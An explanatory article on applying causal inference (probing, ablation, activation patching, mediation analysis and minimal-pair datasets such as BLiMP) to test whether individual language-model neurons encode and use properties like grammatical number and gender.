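# Causal inference for linking individual neurons in language models to linguistic properties

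## Background: neurons, linguistic properties and causal effects

Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with whether one thing causes another or is only correlated with it. Since about 2017, researchers have applied it to the internal workings of language models, the programs behind chatbots and machine translation. In particular, they use it to test whether a single neuron, out of many thousands, represents a property of the text, such as plural number, grammatical gender or the language the text is in.

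Looking at a neuron's values on example words cannot establish whether the model uses that neuron. For example, someone might easily call a neuron the plural neuron because it has high values on *authors*, *lakes* and *children* and low values on *author*, *lake* and *child*. The model might still not use it for anything, even if many more words fit the pattern.

### From text to next-word probabilities

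A language model takes text and returns a probability for every word that could come next. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. An attention block moves information between token positions, so that the vector at *lake* in "The author near the lake" can include information about *author*, three words earlier. A feed-forward block, also called an MLP (for multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. Each block adds its result to the vector already at each position, and these running sums are called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into next-word probabilities. BERT, an older model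 that many of the studies use, has a similar internal structure but predicts a masked word anywhere in the sentence.

### What counts as a neuron

A neuron is one number in one of these vectors, and its activation is the value that number takes at one token position for one input. A model contains several kinds of vector, so the term can cover different things. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use it for any single dimension of any component's output, which gives 768 neurons for a layer of BERT-base and 64 for one of its attention heads. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use the term about as broadly but acknowledge that neurons in different places often encode different types of features.

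Two kinds of neuron matter most for linguistic properties: MLP hidden units and residual-stream coordinates. An MLP hidden unit sits inside a feed-forward block. The block multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a longer one (3,072 numbers in the small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, compared with 768 in its residual stream), applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. Each hidden unit therefore has a fixed vector, which the block adds to the residual stream in proportion to the unit's activation. A residual-stream coordinate is one entry of the running sum to which the blocks add their outputs. Every earlier block has contributed to it, every later block receives it, and little in the architecture favours a single coordinate over a mixture of several.

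Papers do not always state which kind of neuron they mean, so the reader sometimes has to infer it from the number of neurons per layer. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, define neurons as the entries of a word's representation in a layer. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, use the same definition and list 768 neurons per layer for GPT-2 small and 1,600 for the largest GPT-2. These numbers match the width of the residual stream, so the neurons are not MLP hidden units. Dai and colleagues, whose work on factual knowledge in BERT Sajjad and colleagues describe, studied neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, and results about one kind of neuron are not evidence about the other.

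### A plural subject and its verb

A linguistic property is a feature of the text that a researcher can vary. Grammatical number is a convenient example because in English it has only two values and visibly affects the verb, which agrees with its subject.

> The author near the lake is
>
> The authors near the lake are

Researchers can test the model by giving it the first five words of either sentence and comparing the probabilities it assigns to *is* and *are*. Finlayson and colleagues made this kind of swap, *author* for *authors*, in six sentence structures with 300 prompts each. One of the six structures puts a prepositional phrase between the subject and verb, which makes the test harder because a system that relied on the nearest noun, *lake*, would choose *is* for both sentences. To get the plural sentence right, the model has to retain the number of *authors* across the three words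 before the verb.

Suppose a neuron's activation at *lake* is reliably high when the subject is plural and low when it is singular. Later layers may take this activation as input, and it may raise the probability of *are*. But the neuron may instead be a by-product whose activation depends on the subject, as thousands of others do, while its outgoing weights are close to zero or cancel one another out. Or it may not respond to plurality at all. Most English plurals end in *s*, do not follow *a* or *an*, and are rarer than their singulars. A neuron that responds to any of these properties will look like a plural neuron until someone tests it on a word like *children*.

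### Encoded and used

A property is *encoded* in a set of activations if someone can recover it from those activations alone. It is *used* if the model's output depends on those activations. Millière and Buckner (2024) illustrate the difference with an analogy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond, good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

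The standard tool for finding out what a model encodes is the probing classifier, described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). A model f maps an input x to an output and produces a representation f_l(x) at layer l. Without changing f, the researcher trains a second, usually simple classifier g to predict a property z, such as singular or plural, from f_l(x). If g does well on sentences outside its training set, the representation encodes z. To study individual neurons, researchers rank them by the weight g gives them, but the ranking depends partly on how g is trained. Sajjad and colleagues explain that one common penalty on the weights (L1) concentrates the weight on a few specialised neurons, while another (L2) spreads it over groups.

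A probe can also memorise its task. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang trained the same probe on randomised labels and subtracted its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real labels. This guards against crediting the model with what the probe learned by itself, but it does not show whether the model uses the property, because the model's predictions play no part in training g. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy demonstrated this limitation with models trained on data in which every example had the same value of the property, so knowing it could not help with the task. Belinkov reports that probes could still learn to predict the property from these models.

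Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, tested both whether BERT encodes number and whether it uses that information. Linear probes could read a noun's number almost perfectly at all 12 layers. The researchers then erased this information by repeatedly training a probe and removing the direction it relied on, until no linear probe could recover number. Erasing it at the subject noun damaged verb agreement, but only up to layer 8. Above that layer, probes could still read the noun's number, but erasing it did not affect the verb. They also found that BERT encodes number in separate directions for nouns and verbs, since erasing the verb directions at the noun did not damage agreement. These results concern directions across the whole vector, not single neurons, but a neuron that tracks the subject's number in layer 10 would pass any probing test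 without contributing to the choice of *are* over *is*.

Lasri and colleagues add that a model can only use information its representations contain, so information must in principle be readable to be used, though readable information may go unused. A particular probe may miss information that is present, so its failure does not show that a neuron is uninvolved. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. Probes recovered accurate counts from some last-layer positions that no longer affected the prediction, but recovered little from some middle-layer positions that did affect it.

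More recent work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed features that only the probe relied on, which changed the probe's output but not the model's behavior. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained probes on the Pythia models, a public series with snapshots from throughout training. The probes were nearly perfect from the earliest snapshot, yet pushing activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and snapshot. This is a single-author preprint that tested a simple push at a single layer. A direction that is good for reading a variable may be poor for changing it, so the result is stronger evidence against inferring control from readability than evidence that the models don't use the variable.

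### Potential outcomes and confounding

Causal inference compares potential outcomes that usually cannot be observed together. For a patient and a drug, these are Y(1), what happens if the patient takes the drug, and Y(0), what happens if the same patient does not. The drug's effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). No one can observe both outcomes, which the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers therefore estimate the average treatment effect instead, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population, by comparing different people.

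The comparison can go badly wrong. Imagine 100 severe cases and 100 mild ones, and a drug that raises everyone's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, from 30% to 40% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild. Of the treated patients 50% recover, and of the untreated 70%. A helpful drug looks harmful by 20 points. The gap splits exactly into two parts:

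> observed difference = effect on the treated + difference between the groups had nobody taken the drug
>
> −20 = 10 + (40 − 70)

This is called confounding. Severity affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, so the raw comparison mixes its effect with the drug's. A randomised experiment avoids this by assigning treatment with a coin toss. Severity then balances out between the groups on average, and so do unmeasured factors, so the comparison comes out near the true answer, 65% against 55%.

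The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied a notation for the difference. P(recovery | drug) is the recovery rate among people who happen to take the drug, 50% in the example. P(recovery | do(drug)) is the rate if someone made everybody take it, which is 65%. A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, shows where the gap comes from. Here the arrows run from severity to drug, from severity to recovery, and from drug to recovery. The do-operator and the coin toss both delete every arrow into the drug and leave the others alone.

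In a language model, the neuron's activation corresponds to the drug, the model's preference for *are* to recovery, and the subject's grammatical number to severity. The subject's number affects both the neuron and, through all the other neurons, the verb. Over ordinary text, the activation and the preference for *are* will therefore rise and fall together whether or not one affects the other. Vig and colleagues note that the input is a common ancestor of every node in the network, so every neuron is normally confounded. We can learn P(are | activation high) by reading activations, but the claim that the model uses the neuron is about P(are | do(activation high)).

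If a neuron represents plurality, changing a noun from singular to plural must change the neuron's activation, and changing that activation must affect the model's output. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) divide causal studies of neurons into those that change the input and record the neuron's activation and those that change the activation and record the output. Mediation analysis combines the two approaches to measure how much of the input's effect on the output passes through the neuron.

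### An unusual experimental subject

Unlike drug researchers, who have to guess at much of the causal graph, researchers who study a language model know the graph, because it is the program. They can also set any variable in it to any value. For example, they can run "The authors near the lake" once unchanged and once with a single activation changed, and everything upstream of that activation stays exactly the same. Vig and colleagues point out that Holland's problem doesn't arise here, because both potential outcomes can be observed for the same input, and the two runs are comparable without randomization.

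This also makes a philosophical definition of causation testable in practice. On the interventionist account, which Millière and Buckner take from the philosopher James Woodward, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability distribution, while all other variables are held fixed. Such an intervention is largely a thought experiment for a patient, but it takes only a few lines of code for a neuron in a language model.

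Some difficulties remain. An average effect depends on which sentences the researcher chooses to average over. Grammatical number is also not a variable in the program, so a researcher can only change it by replacing a word, such as *author* with *authors*. This also changes the spelling, the token and how common the word is, any of which could confound the result. The researcher may therefore be certain that a neuron affects the output but still be guessing when they label it "plural". Finally, Millière and Buckner observe that a complete mathematical description of a model would, on its own, be useless for explaining what the model does in a given context.

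### From reading neurons to changing them

The oldest method is to inspect a network's neurons directly. Mueller and colleagues trace it to the 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues that popularised backpropagation, the usual way of training networks. Rumelhart's group inspected every weight and activation of their small networks. In 2015 and 2016, Karpathy, Li and their co-workers did the same by hand for recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation, and that a much-discussed sentiment neuron followed in 2017. Probing classifiers replaced visual inspection with a score. Köhn and Gupta's group published what may be the first such studies in 2015, and in 2019 Dalvi and colleagues used probe weights to pick out individual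 neurons automatically.

Researchers also began to intervene on models' activations. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust the activations of a recurrent model. Its verb agreement improved, and they concluded that probes can find features the model uses. Elazar and colleagues later removed properties that probes could detect accurately and often found that the model's performance suffered little, so probes do not always find such features. Others switched neurons off (ablation), by analogy with brain lesions. Lakretz and colleagues used ablation in 2019 to identify units that track grammatical number in a recurrent model. In 2020 Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to this area with a study of gender bias in GPT-2, and a year later Finlayson and colleagues used it to study subject-verb agreement.

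## Stating the causal claim

A researcher who says "this neuron represents plural" could be making any of three causal claims:

- Response: changing the subject from singular to plural changes the neuron's activation.
- Effect: changing the neuron's activation changes the model's output, in this case its preference for *are* over *is*.
- Mediation: changing the subject from singular to plural changes the output by way of the neuron.

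According to Lee and colleagues, Kádár and co-workers tested for a response by removing single words from short word sequences and measuring how much a neuron's activation changed each time. Dai and co-workers tested for an effect by suppressing or doubling the activations of neurons in BERT and measuring how well the model could fill in a missing fact. Finlayson and colleagues tested for mediation by keeping the sentence the same and giving a neuron the activation it would have had with a plural subject instead of a singular one.

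Response and effect can both hold without mediation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.2 when the subject is singular and 0.5 when it is plural, and the model's preference for *are* only starts to rise once the activation passes 3. The neuron responds to number, and setting it to 5 changes the verb. But number only moves the activation between 0.2 and 0.5, which makes no difference to the verb. Response and effect can also hold without mediation across a set of sentences, if the neuron responds to number only in short ones and affects the verb only in long ones. Mediation implies both response and effect. If giving a neuron its plural activation changes the output on some prompt, then on that prompt the activation must differ between singular and plural, and the output must depend on it.

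Showing that a neuron affects the output is not very informative by itself. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, so the experiments just reproduce the network's architecture. Almost any neuron will slightly shift the probability of *are* if researchers change its activation enough. The causal claim becomes informative once they state how much they changed the activation and how much the output changed.

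### Which way the effect runs

Changing a neuron cannot change the grammatical number of the subject, because the subject is part of the input. *Authors* is plural whatever value a researcher gives the neuron. When people write that a neuron affects grammatical number, the claim therefore has to be about something that comes after the neuron. Usually this is the output, such as the choice between *is* and *are*. It can also be the model's later processing. For example, a researcher might change a neuron in layer 3 and check whether a probe in layer 9 still classifies the subject as plural. An effect on a probe is weaker evidence than an effect on the output, because *Decodability is Not Causality* changed a probe's predictions without changing the model's behaviour.

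When a model writes a text, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. A neuron can therefore influence the grammatical number of a noun that appears three words later. But that noun is a new variable, and the neuron affects it through the model's output.

The architecture rules out some other effects. In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, a neuron's activation at *author* cannot depend on any later word. A neuron in the last feed-forward block at *author* also cannot affect the model's prediction of the verb after *lake*, because no attention block follows to move its output to that position. An experiment that shows either effect probably has a bug.

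### Necessary and sufficient

A neuron is necessary for the plural verb, on a given set of prompts, if removing its plural activation removes the preference for *are*. It is sufficient if supplying its plural activation on a singular prompt produces that preference. Both necessity and sufficiency depend on the activations of the other neurons.

Two small hypothetical models each have two neurons, A and B, whose activations are 0 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The "either" model chooses *are* if at least one neuron is at 1, and the "both" model chooses *are* only if both are.

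| Run | A | B | "Either" model | "Both" model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular prompt, unchanged | 0 | 0 | is | is |
| Plural prompt, unchanged | 1 | 1 | are | are |
| Singular prompt, A set to 1 | 1 | 0 | are | is |
| Plural prompt, A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | are | is |

In the "either" model, A is sufficient but not necessary, because B is also sufficient on its own. In the "both" model, A is necessary but not sufficient. The two models behave identically on unchanged text.

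Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn researchers against describing components as *the* mechanism because changing them changed the behaviour. That description would require the components to be both necessary and unique. They describe activation patching as evidence of sufficiency, but this depends on the direction of the copy. Copying plural activations into a singular run tests sufficiency, while copying singular activations into a plural run tests necessity. Joshi and colleagues endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's recommendation to do both.

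### Writing down the estimand

Real neurons are rarely all-or-nothing, so researchers have to decide what quantity they want to measure. Joshi and colleagues define an estimand as the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly, and an estimator as a procedure that approximates it from data. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes estimands for this kind of experiment as the average of a score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. For an imaginary plural neuron, a full statement needs five parts:

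| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Population of inputs | "The … near the lake", with a singular subject from a list of 200 nouns |
| Intervention | Give hidden unit 412 in layer 6 the activation it has when the subject is plural |
| Token position | *lake*, the last word before the verb |
| Output measure | log P(*are*) − log P(*is*) |
| Comparison | The same prompt with no intervention |

The estimand is then:

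> average over the prompts of (output measure with the intervention − output measure without it)

Changing any part changes the claim. If the intervention sets the unit to zero, the estimand concerns the removal of a signal rather than the difference between singular and plural. If the output measure is P(*are*) alone, a neuron that makes every verb more likely will look like a plural neuron. The token position matters because the same hidden unit has separate activations at *author* and *lake*, and may affect the verb from only one of them. Asiaee gives an example from experiments that swap internal variables between two inputs. Swapping each variable with probability 0.1 tests an explanation under mild disturbance, and 0.5 tests it under severe disturbance, so a good score on the mild test does not show that the explanation holds under severe disturbance.

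Researchers often rescale the output measure so that it runs from no recovery to full recovery:

> recovery = (patched − singular) / (plural − singular)

Suppose the output measure is −2 on the singular prompt, +3 on the plural one, and −1 when the singular prompt runs with the neuron's plural activation. Recovery is then 1/5, or 0.2. Asiaee sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, because the paper's statistical guarantees require a bounded score. This hides the difference between a neuron that pushes the model towards *is* and one that does nothing, since both score 0.

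Averages can also hide effects. A neuron that raises the preference for *are* on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half has an average effect of zero, even though it changes the preference on every prompt. In *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) average absolute changes instead, though they evaluate directions in a layer rather than single neurons. This prevents the cancellation but discards the sign, which is needed to support a claim about plurality.

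Even with a well-chosen estimand, the estimate has a margin of error that depends on the number of prompts. For a score between 0 and 1, averaged over 300 prompts drawn at random from the population, Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest bound that Asiaee uses, gives a 95% margin of about ±0.08. A neuron with a true average recovery of 0.03 would be hard to tell from one whose true average is zero.

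### Pearl's three rungs

Pearl sorts causal questions on a three-rung ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues apply this ladder to interpretability, using the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests.

On the rung of association, a researcher checks whether some activations predict refusal. If they do, refusal can be read from that layer, but the layer may not produce it. On the rung of intervention, the researcher replaces the activations and sees whether the refusal rate changes. A positive result holds for the conditions tested, but it does not establish that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will carry over to new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get round a refusal). On the counterfactual rung, the researcher asks what change in the activations would have made the chatbot refuse a particular harmful prompt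 that it complied with. The answer applies only to that run. Joshi and colleagues hold that evidence from one rung never supports a claim on a higher one.

The associational claim about the plural neuron is that its activation is high when the subject is plural. The interventional claim is that changing the activation changes the verb, on average, over some set of prompts. The counterfactual claim is that on "The authors near the lake", where the model chose *are*, it would have chosen *is* if the activation had been lower. A claim about how the neuron responds to plural subjects can be associational, if a researcher records the neuron over ordinary text, or interventional, if the researcher swaps *author* for *authors* in the input.

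Joshi and colleagues also audited 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the rung of each method with the rung of the wording. The wording was higher in 53.5% of the claims they could score, usually by one rung. In a typical case, researchers patch some activations and then claim to have found "the circuit" for a behaviour. Language models did the coding with partial human checks, and different models agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was. A bigger weakness is that the coding rules put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, although Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can read the property. The figure drops to 47% if claims that overstep only through conventional phrasing count as acceptable. The audit is good evidence that readers could misunderstand these papers, but it provides little evidence about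 whether the findings are correct.

### Explanations the evidence cannot separate

Joshi and colleagues use "equivalence class" to mean a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which we can tell apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. The number of hypotheses that remain possible therefore depends on which experiments researchers have run.

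A researcher who only reads activations cannot tell the "either" model from the "both" model, but setting A to 1 on a singular prompt distinguishes them. The same test does not distinguish the "either" model from an "A-only" model, in which B has no effect on the verb, because each produces *are*. Setting A to 0 on a plural prompt does, because the "A-only" model switches to *is* while the "either" model still produces *are*.

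The neuron's label has the same problem. "Plural" and "ends in *s*" belong to the same equivalence class until the prompts include words like *children*. Joshi and colleagues give the example of honesty and formality. If the two always vary together in the examples, we cannot tell from the data which one a component corresponds to.

More data of the same kind does not help to distinguish explanations that fit it equally well. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image classifiers on 60,000 examples in which the colour of the ink varied with digit size. The classifiers made no errors on new images of the same kind, but when the researchers edited single digits, the classifiers' answers disagreed with the shapes on 26% of the edits, the same rate as labels that follow colour. Their method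 picks interventions on which the remaining candidate explanations disagree, then discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It guarantees a correct result only if the true explanation was among the candidates at the start. In one test the network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, and 20 random follow-up interventions refuted 69% of the guarantees about that unit. Similarly, a researcher who tests plurality against a final *s* has left out the true explanation if the neuron tracks how common a word is.

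An estimand is identifiable if the evidence leaves only one possible value for it. The effect of setting a neuron to a particular activation on a particular prompt meets this standard, since anyone can run the model and measure it. That measurement doesn't establish that the neuron is *the* plural neuron, because getting from an effect to a mechanism takes further assumptions, such as that the patch did not activate a parallel route that is normally dormant. Lin and Liu (2026) make this distinction in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, writing that "Validation is not identification." They mention a study by Huang and co-workers that ablated single neurons in GPT-2 XL without stating the assumption that single neurons are the right units to study. None of the ten papers in their main audit had a section on such assumptions,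 though six discussed them in part. Lin and Liu picked the ten by hand, so the count is weak evidence about the field as a whole, and a paper can state its assumptions without a separate section.

### Which counterfactuals are out of reach

Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims about language models are largely unverifiable, and that most of those in the literature are interventional claims worded as counterfactuals. Their example of a counterfactual question is whether a model that completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with *Paris* would have produced *Rome* if layer 5 had had the activations it has on "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method answers such questions in three steps: abduction (inferring the unobserved background factors behind this particular case), action (changing the variable of interest), and prediction (working out the result with the background held fixed).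 According to Joshi and colleagues, activation patching performs only the action step, because it lacks the causal model that the other two need.

With a patient, abduction is the hard part because nobody knows everything about the patient's body that affected the recovery. A language model with fixed weights has no such hidden factors. Asiaee treats the input as the only outside variable and notes that, for a fixed input and intervention, the activations and output are deterministic. Zhao and colleagues rely on the same fact to justify counterfactual experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats what a network would output if one activation were forced to a chosen value as a well-specified causal question. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines the operation for deterministic causal models in general as running the model on one input while forcing a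 node to the value it would have on another input. The Eiffel Tower question has this form, with the prompt as the background, the patch as the action, and the rest of the run as the prediction.

The same reasoning covers necessity on a single prompt. Joshi and colleagues express it as the difference between the output with a component set to zero and the output without that change, and they place it on the counterfactual rung. But one extra run of the model is enough to measure this difference. Their position is therefore too strict for questions about activations. They partly allow for this by listing as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

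Practical obstacles prevent researchers from testing other counterfactuals. To show that no other pair of neurons could have produced the plural verb, a researcher working on GPT-2 small would have to try about 680 million pairs of MLP hidden units (12 layers of 3,072 each), and testing all larger groups is infeasible. To learn whether a neuron would still track number if the training text had contained no irregular plurals, someone would have to train a different model. If a model sampled its words from its output probabilities, a rerun matches the original only if someone saved the random draws. Outsiders cannot patch a model if its owner gives them no access to its activations.

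If a researcher reruns a model with a neuron set to a value it never takes on any text, the output comes from a state the model could not have reached by itself, so the result may not show what the neuron does when the model processes text. The ablations in *The Tangled Web They Weave* avoid this by changing the input and passing it through the unchanged network. But this also changes other neurons' activations, so the researcher can no longer attribute the result to a single neuron.

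Counterfactuals about concepts are harder still. If we ask whether the model would have chosen *is* had a given activation been 0.2, we have specified a variable in the program and a value for it. But if we ask whether it would have chosen *is* had it taken the subject as singular, we still have to decide which activations amount to taking a subject as singular, and which ones should stay fixed while those change. Joshi and colleagues are therefore right to demand an explicit causal model here.

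Suppose a model prefers *are* after "The sheep near the lake", which could also continue with *is*. A researcher cannot swap in the singular form of "sheep", because it is the same word. They could write "The lone sheep", but this adds a word with other associations. Or they could set the neuron thought to encode plural number to its usual value for singular subjects. If the model then switches to *is*, they have learned what that activation does on that prompt. They cannot conclude that the model now treats the sheep as singular without assuming that the neuron encodes number, which is the claim they were testing.

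## Building inputs that differ only in the property

To find out whether grammatical number affects a neuron, a researcher treats number the way a drug trial treats a drug. Each prompt runs once with a plural subject and once with a singular one, and the estimand is:

> average over the prompts of (activation with a plural subject − activation with a singular subject)

In Pearl's notation, the average effect of grammatical number on a neuron's activation is E[activation | do(plural)] − E[activation | do(singular)]. The hard part is writing two texts that differ in number and as little else as possible, because changing the number means changing a word.

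### Where the sentences come from

Researchers get their sentences in four main ways, which trade control against realism.

| Source | What the researcher controls | What is left to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs written by hand | Every word except the one that carries the property | Little, since a person can only write so many |
| Templates filled from word lists | Sentence structure and all the fixed words | The words in the slots |
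| Natural sentences, edited | Within a pair, everything but the edited words | Structure, topic and length from one pair to the next |
| Samples from a corpus | Whether the property is present | Everything else |

"The author near the lake" and "The authors near the lake" form a minimal pair because they differ only in whether "author" is singular or plural. With 200 nouns and 10 places, the template "The [noun] near the [place]" gives 2,000 such pairs.

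Sentences sampled from a corpus are the most realistic inputs, but also the easiest to misread. For example, a neuron might ignore number altogether but have an activation of 1 in academic prose and 0 in fiction. If 60% of the plural sentences in a corpus are academic, 30% of the singular ones are, and the rest are fiction, the average activation is 0.6 for plurals and 0.3 for singulars. The neuron appears to respond to number, but changing the number of the noun within each sentence would leave its activation unchanged.

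### BLiMP

The best-known collection of minimal pairs is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues introduced in *BLiMP* (2019). It has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena. Warstadt and colleagues call the sets "paradigms", but later papers often call them "phenomena". A script generates the sentences by filling linguists' templates with items from a vocabulary of over 3,000. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one item, counting a phrase such as *drop by* as one item. Twenty people judged each of five pairs from every set, and for 96.4% of these pairs the majority agreed with BLiMP about which sentence was acceptable.

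The script sometimes produces sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues reply that both sentences in such a pair are equally implausible, so the difference between them still comes from the grammar. That is a fair answer for comparisons within a pair, but it doesn't show whether a neuron behaves the same way on ordinary text. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also criticises the templates' low structural diversity, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports that the sentences average fewer than 10 tokens.

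For anyone looking for a plural neuron, there is a bigger problem. BLiMP contrasts acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones, not singular with plural. One of its pairs is "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". If a neuron's activation differs between them, it may be tracking the plural noun or the mistake. Other BLiMP pairs keep the noun and change the determiner instead, as in "Rachelle had bought those chair", and a researcher can combine both changes:

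| | *chair* | *chairs* |
|---|---|---|
| *that* | correct | wrong |
| *those* | wrong | correct |

The effect of the noun's number is the average activation in the *chairs* column minus the average in the *chair* column. Each column has one correct and one incorrect sentence, and uses each determiner once, so the effects of correctness and determiner cancel in the subtraction, provided that the effects are additive.

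In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used BLiMP in its original form to study residual-stream coordinates in seven models. For each phenomenon, they recorded activations at the last token and kept the 1% of neurons whose activations differed most in size between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Lists from two halves of the same 1,000 pairs shared 63% to 95% of their neurons. To check whether the templates alone caused this overlap, they took only the grammatical sentences, relabelled half of them as ungrammatical and repeated the procedure. The overlap dropped to about 1%, the level expected by chance.

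These neurons respond consistently to broken grammar, which is different from responding to plurals. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that grammatical knowledge goes beyond detecting violations. Their method ignores the sign of the activations, so it would miss a neuron whose activation is +1 for one kind of sentence and −1 for the other.

### Editing real sentences

In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) edited sentences from two Spanish collections instead of using templates. Using a record of which word depends on which, their algorithm changes one noun and every word that has to agree with it. *El programador talentoso escribió el código* ("the talented programmer wrote the code") becomes *La programadora talentosa escribió el código*. The second *el* stays because it agrees with *código*.

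They edited gender only in nouns for living beings. *Puente* ("bridge") is always masculine, so it has no feminine version to compare it with. In causal inference, the requirement that every case could have received either treatment is called positivity. English number has similar exceptions, since *furniture* has no plural and *scissors* has no singular.

The algorithm leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, even when the result is odd. For example, "The woman gave birth to 6 babies" becomes "The man gave birth to 6 babies". This is useful because it breaks the usual link between a noun's gender and the topic. Much of what a probe learned from unedited text was context, so its accuracy at predicting gender from a whole-sentence vector fell from over 90% to about 60% when the test included edited sentences.

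Amini and colleagues measured the average change in the whole vector that BERT produces for a noun. Each entry of that average is the effect on one residual-stream coordinate, so the same data could describe single neurons. Estimates from edited pairs were similar across the two collections, while estimates from comparing unedited masculine and feminine sentences seemed to depend more on the collection.

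A native speaker checked 100 of the edits and accepted 73. Amini and colleagues also found that gender effects estimated from 2,740 template pairs differed substantially from those estimated from natural sentences, and they attribute the difference to the templates. But this comparison may be confounded, because they added *handsome* or *pretty* to the English templates to force the right gender in translation. If those adjectives remained in the Spanish, the pairs differed in more than gender.

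People have to write the edits when the property is one of meaning, because no inflection rule can turn praise for a restaurant's food into a complaint. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews by changing one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping everything else constant. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. Changing the food from bad to good raised the human star rating by 1.84 on average, and the rating predicted by a BERT model by 1.90.

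CEBaB measures effects on the model's output, but researchers could record neurons on the same pairs. They would have to check the wording, though, because the labels show only that the other aspects stayed the same, and many edits rewrote a large part of the review. A neuron that responds to the word *terrible* could be mistaken for a food-quality neuron.

When an input can't be edited, matching may be a reasonable substitute. Abraham and colleagues tested several methods for predicting the effect of an edit, and most did worse than a simple baseline that replaced the edited review with a different one that had the desired labels.

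### Confounders in text

Word identity is the easiest confounder to deal with. If the plurals are *authors* and *children* and the singulars are *lake* and *idea*, the comparison mixes grammatical number with whether the noun refers to people, so every noun should appear in both singular and plural form.

Frequency can still differ within a pair, because a noun's singular and plural are rarely equally common. A researcher can't fix this within a pair but can balance it across pairs by including nouns whose plural is more common than the singular, such as *parents*. If the activation rises for those plurals too, rarity is not the explanation. As a related control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues swapped nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences for others of similar length and frequency. The neurons that responded to these swaps overlapped by 13% with the agreement neurons, which is only somewhat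 lower than the 15% to 23% overlap between neurons for different types of agreement.

Length, position and tokenisation are hard to vary separately. If the tokeniser keeps a singular noun whole but splits its plural into two pieces, the plural prompt is one token longer and every later word moves one place to the right. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026), citing earlier work by Voita and colleagues, reports that a neuron's usual activation depends on the token's position and kind. The extra token alone could therefore change the activation at *lake*. A word can also correspond to different tokens in different places. In the code model that Wilam studied, *for* at the start of a line and *for* after an indent have input vectors as unrelated as a random pair. The usual remedy is to keep only nouns whose singular and plural are each one token, which restricts the result to fairly common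 words.

The property under study tends to occur with others. For example, plural subjects follow *these* and *many*, while singular ones follow *this* and *a*. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) distinguishes a property's isolated effect from its natural effect. The isolated effect requires the rest of the text to have the same distribution with and without the property, while the natural effect includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. For plurality, the natural effect would include the effect of words like *these*. Minimal pairs measure an isolated effect because the singular and plural subjects appear in the same frames.

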